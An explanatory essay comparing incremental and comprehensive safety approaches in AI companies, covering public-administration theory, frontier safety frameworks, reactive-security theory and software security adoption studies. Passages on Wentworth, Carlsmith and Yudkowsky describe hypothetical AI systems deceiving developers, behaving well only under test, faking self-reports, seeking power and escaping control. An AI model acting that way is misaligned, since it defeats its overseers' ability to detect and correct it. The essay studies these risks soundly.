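# Incremental and comprehensive approaches to safety practice in fast-moving AI organizations

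## What is the difference between an incremental and a comprehensive approach to safety?

Organizations that work with hazardous technology use tests, controls, reviews and habits to keep their work from harming people. An organization that takes an incremental approach adopts these safety practices one small change at a time and uses what it learns from each change to choose the next. One that takes a comprehensive approach first sets out the full range of hazards, the standards for each and the actions required, and then implements the whole plan. The choice is hardest where the technology moves quickly, because a comprehensive plan can go out of date before anyone carries it out, and a series of small fixes can leave a large danger unaddressed.

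Suppose a company expects to have a stronger AI model in six months. Its staff already know of some weaknesses, such as a filter that misses certain requests for help with cyberattacks and too many employees being able to copy the model's weights, the file a thief would need to run the model elsewhere. The safety team could start repairing these next week and learn from each repair. Or it could spend the first three months writing a full standard that lists the dangerous things the new model might be able to do, the tests for each, and the protections that must work before release. The repairs would lower risk at once, but they address faults in the present model. Writing a standard would prepare the company for the next model, though the team would have to guess at abilities it hasn't yet seen, and the standard would protect nobody until people carried it out.

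### Muddling through and mixed scanning

Scholars of public administration have argued over this choice since the political scientist Charles Lindblom published *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959). Lindblom's example is an official in charge of inflation policy. Under what Lindblom called the "root" method, the official lists every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable business profit and the protection of small savings, and works out how much of one is worth how much of another. The official then outlines every possible policy, from abolishing markets to removing all public controls, compares them using economic theory, and picks the one that achieves the most. Under the "branch" method, the official takes level prices as the main goal, weighs it against a few other goals, ignores the rest for now, and compares a handful of policies that differ only a little from the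 present one.

The branch method has an obvious drawback, which Lindblom acknowledged. University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a set of course notes on his article, lists what the method neglects: important possible outcomes, alternative policies and values. The two methods also have different tests for a good policy. Under the root method, analysts must show that the policy is the best means to stated goals, while under the branch method it is enough that people agree on it, even if they want it for different reasons. For example, two engineers who disagree about whether theft or misuse is the greater danger can still agree to cut the number of people with access to the weights.

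Lindblom accepted the cost because nobody, in his view, understands the social world well enough to predict the results of a large change. He gave four reasons why small steps avoid serious and lasting mistakes:

- Past steps give the policymaker knowledge of what similar steps will probably do.
- No single step has to settle the problem, so none requires predictions beyond anyone's knowledge.
- Each new step tests the predictions behind the step before it.
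- The policymaker can often put an error right sooner than if the steps were large and far apart.

Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020) applies the passage to American weapons programs. Officials tend to judge a new program by its projected lifetime cost, which forces them to forecast technology, threats and the economy many years ahead. An AI company that writes a standard for a model it has not yet trained faces a similar forecasting problem over a much shorter period.

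Pal (2011), in *Assessing incrementalism*, used later research on policymaking to test five of the assumptions behind Lindblom's argument. Two held up well: that human reasoning is limited, and that practical knowledge deserves weight. The assumption that officials can reverse small decisions held up less well, because it was challenged by work on path dependency, the tendency of early choices to make later changes difficult. This seriously limits how far the argument applies to safety, because Lindblom's fourth reason depends on decisions being reversible. A company can tighten a filter quickly, but it cannot recall model weights that it has released for anyone to download.

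The sociologist Amitai Etzioni raised a different objection in 1967. He agreed that the root method was utopian, since no decision-maker has the resources it calls for. But he argued that decision-makers who move in small steps miss chances for major innovation, and that the direction of those steps often comes from an earlier, larger decision. After the Second World War, the United States decided to contain the Soviet Union, and its many small decisions about Greece, Turkey and Iran that followed make little sense without that one. Etzioni also thought that small steps fail in emergencies. At the start of the Korean War, the United States had to double defense spending as a share of national output within a year, and yearly adjustments of a few percent would have been too slow.

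His alternative was "mixed scanning". *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) defines it as a hierarchy in which fundamental decisions set the direction and incremental decisions work out their details or prepare for them. "Scanning" means gathering information, evaluating it and drawing conclusions. The approach includes rules for dividing effort between the broad and detailed levels, and the division shifts as the situation changes. The company with six months to prepare might spend two weeks on a rough review of every hazard it can think of, choose the two that could do the most damage, write firm standards for those, and handle the rest with small fixes. It would also schedule another broad review, and hold it sooner if testers found unexpected behavior in its AI model.

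Lindblom and Etzioni both wrote mainly about governments, and neither measured accidents or injuries. Mixed scanning in particular has been widely discussed, but there is very little empirical research on it. Their arguments give reasons to expect each approach to succeed or fail under certain conditions, but do not show that it does.

### Four properties of a safety policy

Part of the trouble in comparing the two approaches is that each label bundles together four properties that can vary separately:

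- coverage, or how many hazards, products and teams the policy applies to;
- timing, or how much of the policy people write down before the danger appears;
- revisability, or how quickly and cheaply the organization can change it;
- binding force, or what happens to someone who ignores it.

An incremental approach to safety need not be reactive, though people often assume it is. A safety team can attack its own filter every month, before any outsider does, and use each result to choose the next repair. Similarly, according to the University of Utah notes on policy in general, a program that proceeds by steps should have measures of success and review dates built in from the start, and working incrementally does not excuse sloppy analysis.

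Similarly, a comprehensive safety document may not be binding. xAI's risk management framework covers both malicious use and loss of control, and sets out quantitative thresholds and procedures, but only as ones the company "may utilize". That wording is quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. The comparison also quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law makes the framework binding without making it broader. It also lets the developer decide much of the content, so a company could comply fully while making only modest promises.

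Three common practices show how the properties combine. The entries describe a typical version of each, and real cases vary.

| Practice | Coverage | Timing | Revisability | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly security patching | Narrow: known flaws in software already in use | Schedule in advance, each fix after someone finds a flaw | High: the content changes every month | Often strong, with internal deadlines |
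| Mandatory company-wide development process | Broad: all product teams, from design to release | Mostly in advance | Low to moderate: a change means retraining many teams | Strong if managers can block a release |
| If-then commitment | Narrow: a few severe dangers | Trigger and response in advance, details often later | Moderate: the company can reissue its policy | From a statement of intent to a legal duty |

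Patching is the clearest example of the incremental approach, but an engineer who skips a patch may face stricter consequences than an executive who departs from a published framework. A mandatory process, such as the one Microsoft adopted for its software in 2004, is closest to the comprehensive approach on every property, though a company may still introduce it team by team.

An if-then commitment is a company's promise that if a model reaches a specified capability, the company will have specified safeguards in place or delay the work. It has features of both approaches. The company thinks through a danger in advance, as under the comprehensive approach, but puts off much of the expense until tests show that the danger is near. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that this avoids paying for safeguards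 too early or installing them too late. The reasoning is sound if tests detect the capability in time, though it comes from companies that use the method.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

If-then commitments are the core of a frontier safety framework, an AI company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. These frameworks first appeared in late 2023. They are comprehensive in a limited sense, because companies write them before the danger arises but cover only a few hazards. The usual hazards are models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, act autonomously, or automate AI research. Ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, generally fall under other policies.

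A framework starts from capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. METR found them in nine of the twelve policies. Microsoft's framework, for example, grades a model's help with weapons from low to critical. The grade is medium if the model gives some help to an existing expert with a known threat, high if it gives meaningful help to a person with a general scientific education, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. These levels are qualitative, which Microsoft defends as more flexible while the science of risk assessment is young. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

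Evaluations then test whether a model has reached a threshold. Nine of the twelve policies specify when or how often the company will run them. Only seven commit the company to drawing out the model's full abilities during testing. Without that step, a poor test can make a dangerous model appear less capable than it is.

When a model crosses a threshold, the framework calls for safeguards, such as protecting the weights against theft, limiting who may use the model, and filtering and monitoring for misuse. The Frontier Model Forum describes a further threshold for the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. A model with a dangerous capability may still be fit for release if the safeguards reliably stop people from using that capability. For cases where they do not, nine of the policies in METR's comparison contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions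 for halting development.

Companies disagree about how to judge the remaining risk. They can compare it with a fixed standard, such as the level of risk at a chosen date, or measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, including rival models. A fixed standard is clear but may hold a company back when competitors are less careful. A marginal standard shifts as rival models and other tools improve, and the Forum warns that it can let risk rise gradually, which it calls "risk creep".

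All twelve policies contain some form of governance, such as internal review or outside oversight, and all twelve say that the company will update them. At least one company does so often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. The second came thirteen months after the first, while four came out between February and May 2026. A company that revises its plan this often is taking small steps within a comprehensive document, much as Etzioni recommended. The number of versions alone does not show whether these steps made the policy stricter or looser.

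The practical reason for frequent revision is the risk of a capability jump, a rise in model ability large enough, within one planning or review period, to make existing safeguards inadequate. Whether an improvement counts as a jump depends on the company as well as the model. An improvement that takes four months is a jump for a company that reviews its safeguards once a year, but may be ordinary progress for one that tests every month and can strengthen its protections within weeks. Three of the policies METR compared, those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, include no commitment on when to run evaluations, so readers cannot tell how large an improvement could occur between tests.

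### What counts as success

Whether an approach "works" depends on the measure, and an organization can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Adoption means that people carry out a practice in their daily work, not just that a written policy includes it. It is usually the easiest thing to count, but published documents are a poor guide to it. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more had joined them by December 2025. By then, twelve companies had published one. How many of those twelve follow their frameworks day to day is harder to establish, and depends partly on safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine how people treat risk when nobody is enforcing a rule. A procedure may call for a tester to report an awkward result the evening before a launch, but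 whether the tester does so depends largely on how colleagues treated the last person who did.

Safety practices are meant to reduce harm, but that reduction is hard to observe. A software company can count break-ins before and after a change, and nuclear engineers can draw on long records of component failures. Developers of frontier AI have no such history for the disasters that most concern them, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that their risk estimates remain largely qualitative. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a safeguard works, since the year might have been quiet without it. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the share of test attacks that get past a filter, which are useful only to the extent that the test attacks resemble real ones.

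Speed of response is how long it takes to get adequate safeguards working after a new danger appears. Suppose the company with the six-month deadline repairs nine of its ten known weaknesses, which is an excellent adoption record. If the new model then turns out to be good at something that none of the repairs addressed, the team has to start its response from scratch, though it has recent practice at making changes quickly. A company that wrote the full standard may already have designed and budgeted for the right safeguard, so its delay could be close to zero. It loses that advantage if the standard covers the wrong dangers, or if the engineers who have to install the safeguard have never tried to.

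## When is it safe to learn from mistakes instead of planning ahead?

A company that improves its safety practices by fixing what goes wrong depends on four conditions:

- people notice the error;
- the company, and the people it could harm, survive the error;
- investigators can find the cause;
- fixes arrive faster than new hazards.

Misuse of a chatbot often meets all four conditions. Someone finds wording that gets past the filter, the conversation appears in the company's logs, the damage is usually limited, and engineers can replay the exchange and adjust the filter within days. Theft of a model's weights may meet none of them. A careful thief leaves few traces, nobody can take the file back, and by the time investigators work out how the thief took it, the company may have a more capable model to protect. Learning from experience can therefore be reckless for some hazards even at a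 company where it is the right approach for others.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies usually do better to recover and learn from errors than to try to prevent them all. He called prevention "anticipation", in which a central authority predicts dangers and stops them before they do damage, for example by forbidding a drug until its maker proves it safe. Recovery, which he called "resilience", relies on many people trying things, failing in small ways and adjusting. A drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases makes a society more resilient.

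Wildavsky's main reason was that people imagine far more dangers than ever occur and cannot tell in advance which ones are real. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes at length his argument that each wrong guess uses up resources and leaves a society less able to cope with the dangers that do arrive. He also thought that the same objects and activities produce both safety and harm, so a ban removes both. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, gives his example of a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If regulators ban it, manufacturers may switch to a substitute about which much less is known.

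He added that wealth makes people safer because it pays for recovery. The Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one killed thousands in Managua, Nicaragua, the following year. But that comparison also partly supports planning ahead, since California already had earthquake rules for its buildings.

Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it, according to Short (1990) in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay that covers the book. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had given a different test a decade earlier in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They wrote that where a small error could spread into a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". The two tests conflict for the worst AI hazards. The first favors resilience because nobody can predict these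 hazards well, while the second favors anticipation because people may be unable to recover from them.

Short, a sociologist, raised several objections. One was unfairness, because the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who gain from the experiment. Another was that companies and governments do not reliably become safer in response to danger, since safety often conflicts with their short-term interests. New York State, for instance, had exempted itself from a fire code that required builders to seal ventilation shafts near mechanical rooms. When electrical equipment caught fire in a state office building in Binghamton in 1981, toxic soot spread through the whole building.

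Short also pointed out that many hazards are found only because scientists look for them, often with government support. This is a serious difficulty for Wildavsky, because it means that learning from error depends on planning. Someone has to decide what to monitor, and pay for it, before anyone can notice an error.

Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, agreed with most of the book but doubted that more wealth always brings more safety. Utah was poorer than Nevada, yet its people lived much longer. Katzman thought good risk management needs both anticipation and a general capacity to respond. Anticipation works well for familiar technologies, while the capacity to respond may be the better investment for unfamiliar ones.

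### A theorem about reacting to attacks

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives a more exact version of the argument, drawn from computer security. It models the choice as a game between an attacker and a defender, who represents a company's head of information security. The company's systems form a map in which each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each link is a step from one state to another. The attacker gets a reward for each point reached.

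The defender has a fixed budget, B, to divide among the links. Spending an amount d on a link raises the attacker's cost of using it by d/w, where w is the link's "attack surface", a measure of how hard it is to defend. A wide hallway similarly needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. Each round has four steps:

1. The defender divides the budget among the links.
2. The attacker, who can see the division, chooses a path through the map.
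3. The defender learns which path the attacker took and the attack surface of each link on it.
4. The attacker collects the rewards along the path and pays the costs.

The defender starts without knowing the links or the rewards and spends nothing on a link until someone attacks it. The defender then keeps a weight for that link and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Each attack through a link multiplies its weight by (1/β)^(1/w), where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half and every w is 1, each attack doubles the weight, so a link that attackers have used three times gets twice as much money as one they have used twice. A very small β would send nearly all the money to the latest target. Barth and colleagues move β toward 1 as attacks accumulate, so that the defender learns from the whole record instead of overreacting to the last attack.

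They compared this defender with the best fixed plan, made by someone who knows the whole map and all the rewards but cannot change the plan later. Over T attacks on a map with N links, the attacker's average profit against the learner exceeds the average profit against the fixed plan by at most

B × √(ln N / 2T) + B × (ln N + m) / T

where m is the average of 1/w over all links. Both terms shrink toward zero as attacks accumulate, so in the long run the learner does about as well as the planner who knew everything.

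The guarantee becomes useful only after many attacks. On a map with 100 links and every w set to 1, no attack can cost more than B, so a bound larger than B guarantees nothing. The bound stays above B for the first ten attacks, then falls to about 21% of B after 100 attacks and 1.6% after 10,000. A second theorem covers the attacker's return on attack, which is total reward divided by total cost. On the same map, with a single way in, it guarantees a return within 10% of what the attacker would get against the best fixed plan only after about 47,000 attacks. These are worst-case figures, and a real defender may do well much sooner, but the guarantees are better suited to frequent attacks such as credit-card fraud than to a danger that appears twice a decade.

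The learner can also do better than a planner who lacks perfect knowledge. Suppose a hall has ten equally exposed doors, and only one leads to anything valuable. A planner who does not know which one has to guard all ten equally, and the attacker's return is ten times what it would be if the planner knew. The learner finds the valuable door by watching where attackers go.

The theorem compares the two defenses against the same sequence of attacks, so the attacker's rewards are identical and cancel out, leaving only the difference in how much the attacks cost to carry out. Barth and colleagues hope that higher costs will persuade attackers to go elsewhere, but they do not prove that a company that reacts will suffer no more damage than one that plans.

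Several assumptions also need checking before anyone applies the result to AI. The defender must be able to see attacks. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do, but it can't once people download the weights and run the model themselves. The defender must also be able to move the budget without penalty. Staff can switch from one filter to another in a day, but rebuilding a data center to resist theft takes much longer. Finally, the benchmark is a fixed plan. If new models keep changing what attackers want and how they can get it, even the best fixed plan will be poor, so matching it is a modest achievement. Barth and colleagues extend the result to a planner who revises the plan a set number of times, which helps only if the revisions keep up with those changes.

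The most important assumptions behind learning from mistakes are that attacks repeat and that the defender survives each one. Attempts to trick a chatbot are very common and most do little damage, but an AI model might escape its developer's control only once. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reacting is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, because the defender gets no "next round" in which to use the lesson.

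### When one mistake is too costly

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied learning without assuming that the learner survives its mistakes. Learning theory usually aims to reduce the average harm from mistakes toward zero, which allows any number of mistakes along the way. In their model, each decision has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these chances. A learner that is 99.9% safe at every step therefore has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

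The learner in this model never observes those chances, but it can ask a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, a learner must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided one every time. They also found that a learner can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often if two conditions hold. The first is that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. The second is that an ordinary learner could pick up the mentor's way of deciding if catastrophe were impossible.

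An organization can therefore learn about unsurvivable errors from someone who already knows how to avoid them. A trainee surgeon has such a person in the room, but a company training the most capable AI model yet built may not, since nobody has handled that model before. A related paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), notes that the same approach can also minimize total irreversible damage. That goal better fits a company that could survive many permanent harms, such as leaks of private data, but should not let them add up.

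An invented example shows how much a single large loss can change the choice. A company faces ten hazards, each of which will strike once unless the company has prepared for it. Each strike costs 1 unit, after which the company fixes the problem for good. The company can instead pay 8 units for a plan that fully prevents six of the ten hazards, chosen at random. Fixing everything afterwards costs 10 units, while planning costs 12, with 8 for the plan and 4 for the hazards it misses.

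If one of the ten hazards instead costs 1,000 units, fixing the hazards afterwards costs 1,009. With the plan, the company expects to pay 8 units plus four-tenths of 1,009, or about 412. The next table varies the number of hazards the plan foresees and keeps its price at 8.

| Hazards foreseen | Expected total if every hazard costs 1 | Expected total if one hazard costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No plan: fix afterwards | 10 | 1,009 |
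| 2 of 10 | 16 | 815 |
| 4 of 10 | 14 | 613 |
| 6 of 10 | 12 | 412 |
| 8 of 10 | 10 | 210 |
| 10 of 10 | 8 | 8 |

When all ten hazards are small, the plan has to foresee more than eight of them to be worthwhile. When one of them would cause a loss of 1,000 units, even a plan that foresees two saves almost 200 units on average. With six hazards foreseen, planning is better on average as soon as the worst one would cause a loss of more than about 4.3 units. If that loss would be 1,000 units but might never happen, planning is still better once the hazard's probability exceeds about 0.4%.

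Planning can also cost less than reacting even when there is no disaster. If the company notices problems so slowly that each hazard causes three incidents before anyone fixes it, reacting costs 30 units and planning costs 20.

The total of 412 is an average that no company would actually incur. The plan covers the large hazard six times in ten, for a total of 12, and misses it four times in ten, for a total of 1,011. The example also assumes that the six foreseen hazards are a random selection, which favors planning. People tend to foresee hazards that resemble past ones, and the largest hazard may be the least familiar. If the plan always misses it, the total is 1,011 units every time, slightly more than with no planning at all. But a company that could identify the large hazard and guard against it alone, using 2 units, would have a total of only 11. Etzioni recommended this kind of division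 of effort.

Wildavsky would have answered that this arithmetic justifies almost any plan if the hazard is terrible enough, even when its probability is tiny. People can imagine an unlimited number of such hazards, and a company that spent 8 units on each would soon have nothing left for the ones that occur. The example therefore supports planning only where some evidence distinguishes a serious danger from a merely conceivable one.

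### Wentworth's argument about iterative design

The AI researcher John Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), applied similar reasoning to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His argument has four steps:

1. In most technical fields people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, and this works well.
2. If the same loop works for alignment, humanity probably survives.
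3. If AI does kill everyone, it will therefore most likely be because the loop failed.
4. People who want to reduce that risk should therefore concentrate on situations in which the loop fails.

Step 2 needs a qualification, because a loop that would eventually succeed may not succeed in time. Step 4 is more doubtful. It assumes that companies will fix visible problems anyway, since customers complain and engineers file bug reports, so extra work on them adds little. But the loop's success is a matter of degree, and if it nearly works well enough, better tests or faster repairs could close the gap.

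Much of Wentworth's essay describes ways the loop might fail, most of which involve people not seeing the problem. In one of his examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and developers train it toward the higher ratings, has the same flaw. It removes the faults that raters notice and favors the ones they miss. An AI that behaves well to deceive its developers would be even harder to correct.

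Other failures arise because nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines someone using an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, without asking whether it could become a bomb. Feedback may also come too late. The effects of leaded gasoline took decades to appear across a population and would not have shown up in a short laboratory test. A sudden rise in AI capabilities might also mean that the first design has to be right.

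*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies to the essay by imagining favorable conditions. The AI is comparable to a thousand very able people working quickly, it thinks in words that humans can read, and its extremely cautious developers set traps to catch bad behavior. The reply argues that staff might then notice a jump in ability and shut the system down. It puts the chance of avoiding disaster from sudden jumps at 75%, from deception at 50% and from confusion about the goal at 30%. These are rough personal guesses, and multiplying them to get an overall chance of about 11% makes the simplifying assumption that the three dangers are independent. On these estimates iteration might succeed, but an 11% chance of avoiding disaster does not justify relying on it.

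In the discussion that followed, Wentworth objected to the reply's prediction that a well-trained AI would search its own thinking for schemes and report them. He argued that training rewards what an AI writes, so the AI could learn to produce convincing reports of such a search without carrying one out. He also thought people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related.

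### Can tests and minor incidents stand in for disasters?

Even if nobody can learn from a disaster, people may be able to learn enough from smaller failures. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt, after practicing under conditions that were less risky but similar enough for the lessons to apply. AI developers could likewise catch a system trying to seize power when it had no chance of success, and study what went wrong.

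A small failure teaches a company more about preventing a large one if both have the same cause. If an employee copies a test file through a gap in the access controls, the company learns something about how a thief could steal the real model weights. A test teaches less if an AI model behaves well because it can tell it is being tested. Carlsmith regards this as a central worry, because an AI might work against attempts to learn its motives. He also suggests making failure more survivable by ensuring that no single AI system ever has enough power to take over.

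Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, accepts that earlier attempts teach people something but doubts that they teach enough, citing two space missions as evidence. The Mars Observer probe vanished in 1993 after an eleven-month flight, probably because fuel vapors had slowly leaked and built up in its pipes. NASA had experience from earlier probes and knew the physics very well, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity. Engineers could repair the Viking 1 lander's software by radio while it was on Mars, but a 1982 update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send a correction.

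These cases show that careful people can learn a great deal and still fail, but they cannot show how much tests on today's AI models reveal about later ones. Several participants in the online discussion of *Irretrievability* made this point and argued that the two sides disagree mainly about how much those tests reveal. A Lawfare review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise treats what happens before the first superhuman AI system as an open question on which their argument depends.

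One participant in the discussion suggested comparing how fast a system goes off course with how fast its controllers can correct it. Viking 1's controllers lost the ability to correct anything. On Mars Observer the fault grew slowly, but no sensor detected it. The same comparison applies to a company's safety team. If the team needs six weeks to close a typical gap, and a model with new gaps arrives every four weeks, the team will fall further behind even if every repair succeeds.

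## What gets software teams to adopt security practices?

A safety team that closes gaps one at a time usually depends on other people to fix them. Software companies have long tried to get programmers to fix flaws that others point out, and several have described what worked.

### Facebook's two attempts with the same tool

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways Facebook used Infer, a static analysis tool that looks for errors in source code without running it.

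At first, Infer ran once a night over all the code for Facebook's Android app and produced a list of issues. The Infer team checked the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none of them, even though the team had worked hard to reduce false alarms to what it thought was less than 20% of reports.

The team then set Infer to run whenever a developer submitted a change for code review, when colleagues read it before it joins the main code. Infer's warnings appeared as comments next to the human reviewers' comments. Developers fixed more than 70% of these issues, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate had not changed.

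This surprised the Infer team but not the developers, who gave two explanations. One was the effort of switching tasks. A developer who gets a warning about old code has to set aside their current work and recall the old code, whereas during code review they are already thinking about the code in question. This only helps if the warning comes quickly. The team aimed for Infer to finish within 15 to 20 minutes and thought that a tool taking an hour or more could be too late.

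The other explanation was relevance. A bug on a nightly list is hard to assign to the right person, since whoever caused it may have left the company. A warning about a new change goes to the person who just wrote it.

The first sample in the comparison was small, and nobody randomly assigned bugs or developers to the two methods. In code review, Infer normally reports only errors that the new change would introduce, while the nightly list could include old faults in code that already seemed to work. Some of the rise in the fix rate may therefore be due to the bugs being newer. When Facebook later added checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, developers fixed only about half of the reported errors.

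Facebook also changed how it delivered the warnings more than it changed its goals. The result is good evidence that people act on small requests that fit into their work, but it does not show that a company should have narrow safety goals.

In *Formal Reasoning*, O'Hearn draws on his work on Infer to contrast two approaches. Under "pay upfront", engineers write detailed specifications and complete proofs before they get any benefit. Under "pay as you go", which he hopes for, each bit of extra effort would bring a measurable gain. Facebook's work on concurrency errors moved toward the second. The team was building a tool to prove that code contained no errors of one type, and planned to launch it in a year. Engineers who were about to rebuild part of the Android app needed help sooner, so the team gave up on proof and released a simpler tool that reported likely errors. That tool led to more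 than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018.

Long lists can still be useful to people whose job is to work through them. Zoncolan, another Facebook tool, searches the company's website code for security and privacy flaws. Security engineers first sorted through all its alarms. Once a type of alarm had proved reliable, the team could also let Zoncolan show it to developers during code review. About a third of the types had reached that stage by 2019. In one six-month period, the tool caught 211 severe flaws at review and 122 more in existing code.

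Google had a similar experience. It failed in 2006, 2009 and 2011 to make a static analysis tool called FindBugs part of its engineers' routine, and later succeeded with other tools, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. In the paper itself, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) write that developers ignore such tools because some are slow or sit outside the normal workflow, while others produce false alarms, warnings that nobody can act on, or reports of errors that never occur in practice. Many development teams still do not use these tools at all, according to *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026).

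### Which practices come first?

Weir, Migues and colleagues (2021) studied adoption on a much larger scale in *Infiltrating Security into Development*, using data from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) program. BSIMM assessors hold about 20 interviews at a company and record which of 121 security activities it carries out. The data cover 322 assessments of 211 companies between 2008 and 2020.

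Weir and colleagues focused on the 43 activities that developers do themselves. They classed 16 as prevention (keeping flaws out of a product), 20 as detection (finding flaws already in it), and 7 as response (dealing with flaws that outsiders discover after release). To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones, they chose five hypotheses in advance and tested their methods on shuffled data first.

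Weir and colleagues expected steady growth in security activities over the 12 years, but the average number fell unevenly until about 2015. Over the next five years, prevention activities roughly doubled and detection activities rose by about 30%. The researchers suggest that the early pattern reflects a varied mix of companies joining the program, and that regulation and growing threats contributed to the later rise.

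Twelve activities each appeared in more than half of the assessments since 2015. They include hiring outside testers to attack the product, using automated tools alongside manual code review, and tracking flaws in released software until someone fixes them. Only two of the twelve are prevention activities. Companies tended to use the twelve together, and at least six of them appeared in 92% of assessments.

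Companies also tended to adopt these twelve activities before the others. An assessment records what a company does on that date but not when it began, so Weir and colleagues could study the order only in the 70 companies assessed more than once. For each later assessment, they measured the share of activities that were new since the previous one, and took a larger share as a sign of later adoption. The share was 29 percentage points higher for the other activities than for the twelve.

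The researchers had predicted that response would come first, then detection, then prevention, but they found no significant difference in timing between response and detection. Prevention came later than detection, but by only 9 percentage points. They argue that prevention lags because it is the hardest to justify commercially. A manager can point to a flaw that has already caused trouble, or to a list of flaws that testers have found, but cannot easily show what a flaw that never existed would have cost. Experience with detection and response eventually provides figures that help justify prevention.

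These data record adoption, not breaches, so they cannot show whether a company with all twelve activities suffered less harm than one with three. An activity may be popular because it is cheap or because customers ask for it, so Weir and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they infer that the most-used activities are probably the most cost-effective. Evidence about harm must come from other sources, such as counts of flaws after Microsoft made its development process mandatory or after Android changed programming language. The companies were also unusually committed to security, since each had a dedicated software security group and put considerable effort into its assessment.

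Weir, Migues and Williams, in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, found that those security groups had a common "starter pack" of 11 activities across the same companies. Six concerned governance, such as writing a security policy, publishing a process and setting checkpoints for projects to pass. Companies therefore often combined practical steps for developers with rules from above, and the data do not show which led to the other. Companies with more security specialists also tended to carry out more activities, with a correlation of 0.69. Extra staff may make adoption easier, or a company that cares about security may invest in both.

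### Do teams adopt published frameworks whole?

Published security frameworks offer teams a ready-made comprehensive plan. To find out whether practitioners use them, Leiden University researchers Wee, Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya analyzed 37 survey responses and interviewed eight people for *I have heard of it* (2024). Of the 37 respondents, 21 (57%) said their project used a custom framework. The paper's discussion section gives a lower figure of 44%, with another 44% using published frameworks and 12% using none. None of the eight interviewees worked on a project that had adopted a published framework in full, and four could not describe or name one.

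Respondents with custom frameworks most often said that their framework fitted their development process and was comprehensive enough for the size of the project. One interviewee's project had picked the most suitable activities from several standard frameworks. This approach lets a team use experts' knowledge without accepting every requirement, but it also lets the team leave out whatever is inconvenient. A company can also design a complete custom framework in advance instead of building it in small steps.

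The study also suggests that outside pressure matters. Ten respondents said their framework had changed in the previous two years. When asked why, eight respondents chose new legal or regulatory requirements and three chose a cyberattack on their own company. The sample was small and came largely from the first author's contacts in Singapore and the Netherlands, so these figures are a weak guide to companies in general.

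### Why small changes win support

In *Small Wins* (1984), the organizational psychologist Karl Weick gave a general explanation of why people take up modest changes more readily than large ones. He defined a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". Fixing one bug before a change goes live fits this definition, but making all of a company's software secure does not, because nobody can say when that job is complete.

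Weick argued, in part, that people who see a problem as huge become stressed and agitated, fall back on old habits and miss signs that the situation has changed. A smaller problem lets them think more clearly and try unfamiliar solutions. Weick made an exception for people who already know what to do and have practiced it thoroughly, because urgency may improve their performance. A company that has rehearsed its response to stolen model weights might therefore respond better if it treats the theft as an emergency.

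The rest of the argument is political. Opponents lose little from a small win, so they have less reason to resist it. People can accept it while disagreeing about the larger goal, as Lindblom had also observed. Success then attracts allies and money, which make a slightly larger step possible.

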